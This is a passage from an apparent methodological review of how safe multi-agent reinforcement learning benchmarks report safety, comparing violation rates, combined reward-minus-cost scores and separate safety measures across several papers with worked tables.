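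Severity and duration can also change independently. *SafeDiSTL* measures both in its traffic task, which limits the number of vehicles in the city centre. One of its comparison methods reduced the worst overload by 21% but the time over the limit by only 1.5%, relative to the team trained without a safety cost. A violation rate would not have shown the improvement if every episode still contained an overload.

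The violation rate doesn't count near misses unless the constraint includes a safety margin. A team that always passes within a millimetre of an obstacle can have the same rate as one that keeps half a metre away, though a small disturbance is much more likely to make the first team collide. Reporting the smallest distance to an obstacle in each episode would distinguish the two. The rate also doesn't account for fault, so Zhang and colleagues' measure counts a careful agent as unsafe when a teammate runs into it.

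The biggest weakness of the violation rate is that a team can score zero by doing nothing, as the Parked team did. Some trained teams come close to this. In Wang and colleagues' formation task, agents trained with MACPO sometimes retreated toward the corners instead of going to their targets. In *SafeDiSTL*'s navigation task, one comparison method had the lowest violation rate in the study, keeping the network connected in 90% of episodes, but it reached the destination in only 13%. Its agents ended up an average of 5.3 metres from the destination, compared with 1.8 metres for the paper's own method.

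A violation rate therefore needs to be reported with a task measure, and the combined training score is a poor one because it already includes safety. Suppose Team A stops colliding but does its task no better. Its violation rate falls from 20% to zero and its combined score rises from −34 to −30, so a reader who used the score as the task measure would conclude that the team had improved at both safety and the task. Task cost without the penalty avoids this double counting, and it stays at 30. Average distance to the target and the share of episodes in which the team finishes would also avoid it.

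The safe success rate combines task completion and safety in one number without choosing a penalty for collisions, but it needs a clear definition of finishing the task. *SafeDiSTL*'s traffic task has none, so the paper reports completed trips and the share of episodes without an overload separately. For navigation, it also reports a "safe return", which replaces the return of every unsafe episode with zero. This works when returns are positive, but in the particle tasks the return is minus the distance to the targets, so zero is the best possible result and a team could get it by crashing in every episode.

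## What benchmarks report, and how rankings change when safety is shown separately

The case for measuring safety separately is older than most cooperative benchmarks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) scores its small tasks with a reward that the agent learns from and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. When the reward leaves out a safety requirement, an agent can earn a high reward and still score poorly on the performance function.

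*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of single-robot tasks that report reward and safety cost separately. The paper also proposed a way to rank methods without weighting safety against reward. Any method that meets the cost limit ranks above any that does not, and only methods that meet it are compared on reward and on the cost accumulated during training.

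### Reporting practice in six benchmarks

Cooperative benchmarks have followed this lead unevenly. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) presents CA-MAMBA, a method that trains teams mostly inside a learned simulator. Shmueli and Shperberg tested it on StarCraft battles, with an added safety cost for lost units, and on running robots with a speed limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Fang and colleagues (a different group from the Wang and colleagues discussed so far), introduces LaMaSafe, a set of tasks whose safety rules are written in ordinary English.

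| Benchmark | Is the penalty in the reward? | Main results | Separate safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (Lowe and colleagues) | Yes | Table of distances and collisions | Collisions per episode |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo (Gu and colleagues) | No | Reward curves and safety-cost curves in separate rows | Safety cost |
| Safety-Gymnasium, multi-agent tasks (Ji and colleagues) | No | Reward and safety cost side by side | Safety cost |
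| Safe particle and running tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, in the plotted score | Curves of the combined score | Violation rate |
| StarCraft with a casualty cost (Shmueli and Shperberg) | No | Win rate and casualties | Units lost, plus survivors of unfinished battles |
| LaMaSafe (Wang, Fang and colleagues) | No, apart from a small bonus for not crashing in the driving task | Reward and violation cost in separate panels | Violation cost, hidden from the agents |

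The oldest entry shows that researchers can train with a penalty in the reward and still report task performance and safety separately. Lowe and colleagues trained on the combined reward, but for cooperative navigation they reported the average distance from the landmarks and the number of collisions. Later users of the task often did not report the two separately. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), for example, compared nine algorithms on it by return alone in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*.

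### A precedent that does not match

Wang and colleagues justify their combined score by saying that it follows the reward design of earlier safe-learning work such as MACPO. But in the MACPO paper, Gu and colleagues used the reward function from an existing set of running tasks unchanged and kept the safety cost out of it. They plotted learning curves for safety cost in one row and for reward in the row below.

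The two papers may differ partly because "combining" reward and cost can refer to training or to reporting. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other method in the MACPO paper, combines them when it updates a policy, but Gu and colleagues never plot the combination as a score. The standard running rewards can also include penalties for control effort and contact forces, but these are unrelated to the distance to a wall, which the safety constraint limits.

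For the particle tasks, Lowe and colleagues would have been the better precedent, since cooperative navigation includes collisions in the reward. For the running robots, Wang and colleagues' own appendix lists forward speed as the reward and closeness to a wall as a separate safety cost. They sum the two only when they define their metrics.

This does not invalidate their comparison, because they score every method in the same way. But readers can't compare their MACPO curve with the reward curve in the original MACPO paper, because only theirs falls when the robot gets too close to a wall.

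### The highest reward and the broken constraint

The MACPO paper by Gu and colleagues plots reward and safety cost separately. It compares two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with three that ignore safety cost: IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO. No method exceeded HAPPO's reward on any task, so a table of rewards alone would have put HAPPO at the top throughout. But all three unconstrained methods largely violated the safety constraints, while both constrained methods learned to satisfy them. Of the two constrained methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward.

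Whether a combined score would have corrected the ranking depends on the scale of the reward. With 1,000 steps per episode and a penalty weight of 1, a team can lose at most 1,000 points, so a team with a reward lead of more than 1,000 would stay ahead even if it spent the whole episode in the unsafe zone.

Shmueli and Shperberg's figures let us check this on a similar robot. In their Ant task, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot, and each step above a speed limit counts as one violation. The table shows results for a strict budget of 0.2 violations per episode. CA-MAMBA appears three times because they tried three rules for adjusting its penalty weight. The last two columns are simple calculations from their averages.

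| Method and training steps | Reward | Safety cost | Reward minus cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA, slow adjustment, 1 million | 2,268 | 24.27 | 2,244 | no |
| CA-MAMBA, faster adjustment, 1 million | 1,618 | 4.07 | 1,614 | no |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | 1,549 | 0.13 | 1,549 | yes |
| CA-MAMBA, PID control, 1 million | 1,289 | 0.91 | 1,288 | no |
| MACPO, 10 million | 859 | 1.21 | 858 | no |
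| MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | 520 | 0.29 | 520 | no |
| MACPO, 1 million | 299 | 0.19 | 299 | yes |

Subtracting the safety cost does not change the ranking. The top team exceeds its budget by a factor of about 120, yet the penalty reduces its reward by only 1%. MAPPO-Lagrangian, trained for 10 million steps, would overtake it only if the penalty weight were raised to about 30.

An even less safe team can get a higher combined score. On a two-legged robot, Shmueli and Shperberg also trained teams that ignored the speed limit, and others that gave reward and safety equal weight in each policy update. Averaged over all runs, the first group earned about 2,617 and broke the limit on 437 steps per episode, while the second earned about 2,032 and broke it on fewer than two. Subtracting the number of steps over the limit from the reward gives 2,180 for the first group and 2,030 for the second.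 The first group's rewards varied so widely between runs that new runs could easily reverse this order, but the existing runs already show clearly which group broke the limit more often.

The sum also gives a poor picture of progress over time. With a looser budget of 25 on the four-legged robot, CA-MAMBA's safety cost fell from 83 after 800,000 training steps, more than three times the budget, to 17 after a million, which is within it. Its reward rose by about 2% over the same period. A curve of reward minus cost would have risen by about 6%, which looks like a slight improvement in running and doesn't show that the team had come within its budget.

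### Winning battles and losing units

Showing safety separately rarely changes which method ranks first in the StarCraft tasks. After 100,000 training steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower casualty cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of map and budget, and it had a higher win rate than both in 22.

Part of this agreement comes from the way Shmueli and Shperberg define the cost. Each lost unit adds 1 to the cost, and if a battle ends with enemies still alive, the team's surviving units usually count as lost too, so a team can't get a perfect safety score by running away. When Shmueli and Shperberg trained a team on a map with eight soldiers per side and set the penalty weight at five times the level that balances reward and cost, the soldiers avoided combat and won no battles. The cost was 8, the maximum, although many of the soldiers may have survived.

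But the rule also puts task performance back into the safety measure. Nearly every battle that the team fails to win costs the whole team, so the average cost is roughly

cost = (1 − w) × N + w × L,

where w is the win rate, N is the number of units and L is the average number of units lost in a won battle. The table uses this formula to split the reported costs on the eight-soldier map.

| Penalty weight | Win rate | Total cost | Part from battles not won | Units lost per won battle |
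|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 63% | 5.28 | 2.96 | 3.7 |
| Adjusted during training | 95% | 2.05 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Equal weight on reward and cost | 97% | 1.75 | 0.24 | 1.6 |

Adjusting the weight during training reduced the cost by 3.23 compared with ignoring casualties. By the same formula, winning more battles accounts for 1.4 to 2.0 of that reduction, depending on whether the extra wins are counted at the old or the new level of losses. The rest came from protecting the soldiers better, which halved losses in won battles. This drop in losses is more informative than the win rate or the total cost, neither of which shows it.

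The ranking of two methods can even reverse when losses are counted per won battle. On a map where each side has two ranged and three melee units, CA-MAMBA had a cost of 2.28 after 100,000 steps, and MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 2.88 after a million. By the same formula, CA-MAMBA lost about 1.5 units per won battle and MAPPO-Lagrangian about 1.4. MAPPO-Lagrangian's results varied too much between runs to establish which method protected its units better, and CA-MAMBA's lower total cost is not evidence that it did.

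A ranking can show that one method is safer than the others, but not whether it is safe enough, which has to be checked against an absolute limit. At 100,000 steps, no method met a limit of zero casualties on any map, and CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 looser limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to meet 5 and met 8 with five million.

These figures also come from training episodes, with no separate evaluation. The averages cover the last 5,000 steps for CA-MAMBA but up to 50,000 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. If a method is still improving, the wider window includes more of its earlier, worse behavior.

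### A cost that winning does not reduce

Shmueli and Shperberg ran a second set of StarCraft experiments with a cost that does not depend on the result of the battle. At each step, the team incurs a cost for every pair of its moving units that are too close together. They compared CA-MAMBA after 100,000 steps with MACPO after a million. This time the two measures ranked the methods differently. CA-MAMBA won more often on nine of ten maps but had a lower collision cost on only four, with one tie. The table shows four of the maps. The return is the game's own score, which also rewards damage and is close to 20 for a clean win.

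| Map | MACPO: return | MACPO: wins | MACPO: collision cost | CA-MAMBA: return | CA-MAMBA: wins | CA-MAMBA: collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 9.24 | 0% | 0.07 | 18.72 | 79% | 0.16 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 5.77 | 0% | 0.00 | 15.49 | 6% | 0.26 |
| 8m | 7.21 | 0% | 0.70 | 17.49 | 71% | 0.58 |
| bane_vs_bane | 19.66 | 88% | 0.65 | 18.20 | 57% | 0.15 |

On the first two maps, MACPO kept its units further apart but never won a battle. On the last map, it won more often, but its collision cost was more than four times as high. Subtracting the collision cost from the return at a weight of 1 would not change the winner on any of the ten maps. MACPO would score higher on 2s3z only if the weight exceeded 100, while a weight of 3 would put CA-MAMBA first on bane_vs_bane.

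### Rules written in English

LaMaSafe goes furthest in separating the safety measure from training. The agents receive rules such as avoiding collisions and blue hazard zones. Wang, Fang and colleagues propose a method that uses language models to judge whether an agent's situation breaks a rule and to turn the answer into an estimated cost. The environment also counts actual violations, but the researchers use this count only for evaluation. A team therefore can't improve its final safety measure by exploiting errors in the estimated cost.

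In one experiment, two four-legged robots had to reach targets in an easy layout. The researchers compared the full method with HAPPO, which does not learn from any safety cost, and with two altered versions of the full method. One replaced the encoded rule with random numbers. The other dropped the language model's yes-or-no judgement, so a situation only had to resemble the rule to incur a safety cost.

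| Method | Reward | Violation cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 | −20.6 |
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 | −9.9 |
| Full method | 11.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| No yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The order by reward is the reverse of the order by safety. Ranking by reward alone would put the team that could not read the rule first, and ranking by violations alone would put first a team so cautious that it earned less than half as much as the full method. Here the combined score, with a weight of 1, picks out the sensible compromise because rewards and violation penalties happen to be similar in size. In the Ant task, the same weight had almost no effect.

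LaMaSafe's driving task separates reward from safety less cleanly. Each car earns 0.2 per step for not crashing and up to 0.8 for speed, so a fifth of the highest possible reward is for safety. The paper also defines the safety measure in two ways. In the task description, a crash has a cost of 5 and any other violation a cost of 1, but in the metrics description, every violation counts as 1. Under the first definition, a cost of 20 could mean four crashes or twenty lesser violations.

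In the robot task, the printed reward formula is minus the distance to the target, which can never be positive, yet all the rewards in the table above are positive. The researchers must have used a different formula, so it is hard to say what a difference of one or two points means in terms of the task.

### Score curves and scatter plots

Wang and colleagues show their main comparison as learning curves of the combined score and as scatter plots in which each method is one point, with cost on one axis and constraint violations on the other. They report that their method beats all the others on the curves and has "nearly the lowest cost and constraint violation" in every scenario.

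The curves compare methods under one trade-off, in which each collision carries a penalty of 10. They also show how quickly and steadily each method improves, which a single point on a scatter plot cannot. The scatter plots can support a more general conclusion, because a method with both a lower task cost and fewer violations than another is preferable however heavily violations are weighted.

The "nearly" in that claim implies that some other method did better on at least one axis in some scenario. Wang and colleagues describe MACPO as strong at preventing violations but overly conservative, so it may be the exception. In that case, the choice between the two methods again depends on how much task performance a violation-free episode is worth. Wang and colleagues' formal constraint allows no violations, so by that standard each point's distance from zero violations matters more than its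 distance from the other points.

The two kinds of plot can also rank teams differently, because a violation rate doesn't measure how long violations last. Suppose one team has a task cost of 30 and collides in 10% of episodes, for eight steps each time. Another has a task cost of 32 and collides in 20% of episodes, for one step each time. The first team is better on both axes of the scatter plot, but its average penalty is 8 and the second team's is 2, so it scores −38, below the second team's −34.

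The cost axis is also unclear. It presumably shows task cost, but the only episode cost the appendix defines is the total that includes the penalty. If the axis shows that total, a collision moves a point along both axes, and the plots do not fully separate task cost from safety violations. The error bars show how much each measure varied, but not whether the runs with the lowest cost also had the most violations. Plotting one dot for each of the eight training runs would show this.

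Several of the paper's other experiments include no separate safety result. The comparison with methods designed for fixed time steps and the test of longer intervals between decisions both report only the distance to the target. Longer intervals left the agents further from their targets on average. They may also have led to more collisions, because they give agents fewer chances to correct their course near an obstacle, but average distance doesn't measure collisions.

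### Going back to one number

Because readers still want to know which method is best, several benchmarks turn their separate measures back into a ranking. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of single-agent planning problems, combines reward and safety cost in a weighted score. It also warns that rescaling the two to a common range (normalising) can make large violations look small.

In an invented example, three methods have a cost budget of 10. Each method's score is its reward divided by the highest reward in the comparison, minus its cost divided by the highest cost.

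| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Score with all three | Score without Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 0.96 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 1,000 | −0.10 | |

Method B's safety cost is four times its budget, but when the comparison includes Method C, that cost is scaled down to 0.04 and Method B ranks first. Without Method C, Method A ranks first by a wide margin. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether the researchers included a third, much worse method.

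Safety Gym's rule avoids this problem because it compares each method with the cost limit, not with other methods. Its weakness is that a small difference in cost can decide whether a method passes or fails. Among the Ant teams trained for a million steps, only MACPO met the limit of 0.2, with a cost of 0.19, so it would rank first with a reward of 299. MAPPO-Lagrangian would fail with a cost of 0.29, despite a reward of 520. Each method's cost varied across runs by more than the difference between the two methods, so another set of runs could reverse the result.

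Shmueli and Shperberg use a measure that doesn't require deciding how many casualties a win is worth. For each StarCraft task, they measure how much more training MAPPO-Lagrangian needs to match CA-MAMBA on both casualties and wins. Among the 23 cases in which CA-MAMBA won any battles, the median was 20 times as much, and in five cases 50 times as much was not enough. Because MAPPO-Lagrangian has to match both results, a high win rate can't make up for heavy casualties. However, the measure compares training efficiency, so a team can do well on it while exceeding its casualty limit.

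Authors who prefer a weighted sum could report the range of weights for which each method comes first. In LaMaSafe's robot experiment, the full method leads the other three in the table for every weight between about 0.08 and 6.5 reward points per violation. In the Ant task, the fastest and least safe team leads at any weight below about 30, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with 10 million training steps leads above that. At a weight of 1, the full method would rank first in the robot experiment and the least safe team would rank first in Ant, but a single score would not show that only the first is a careful team.
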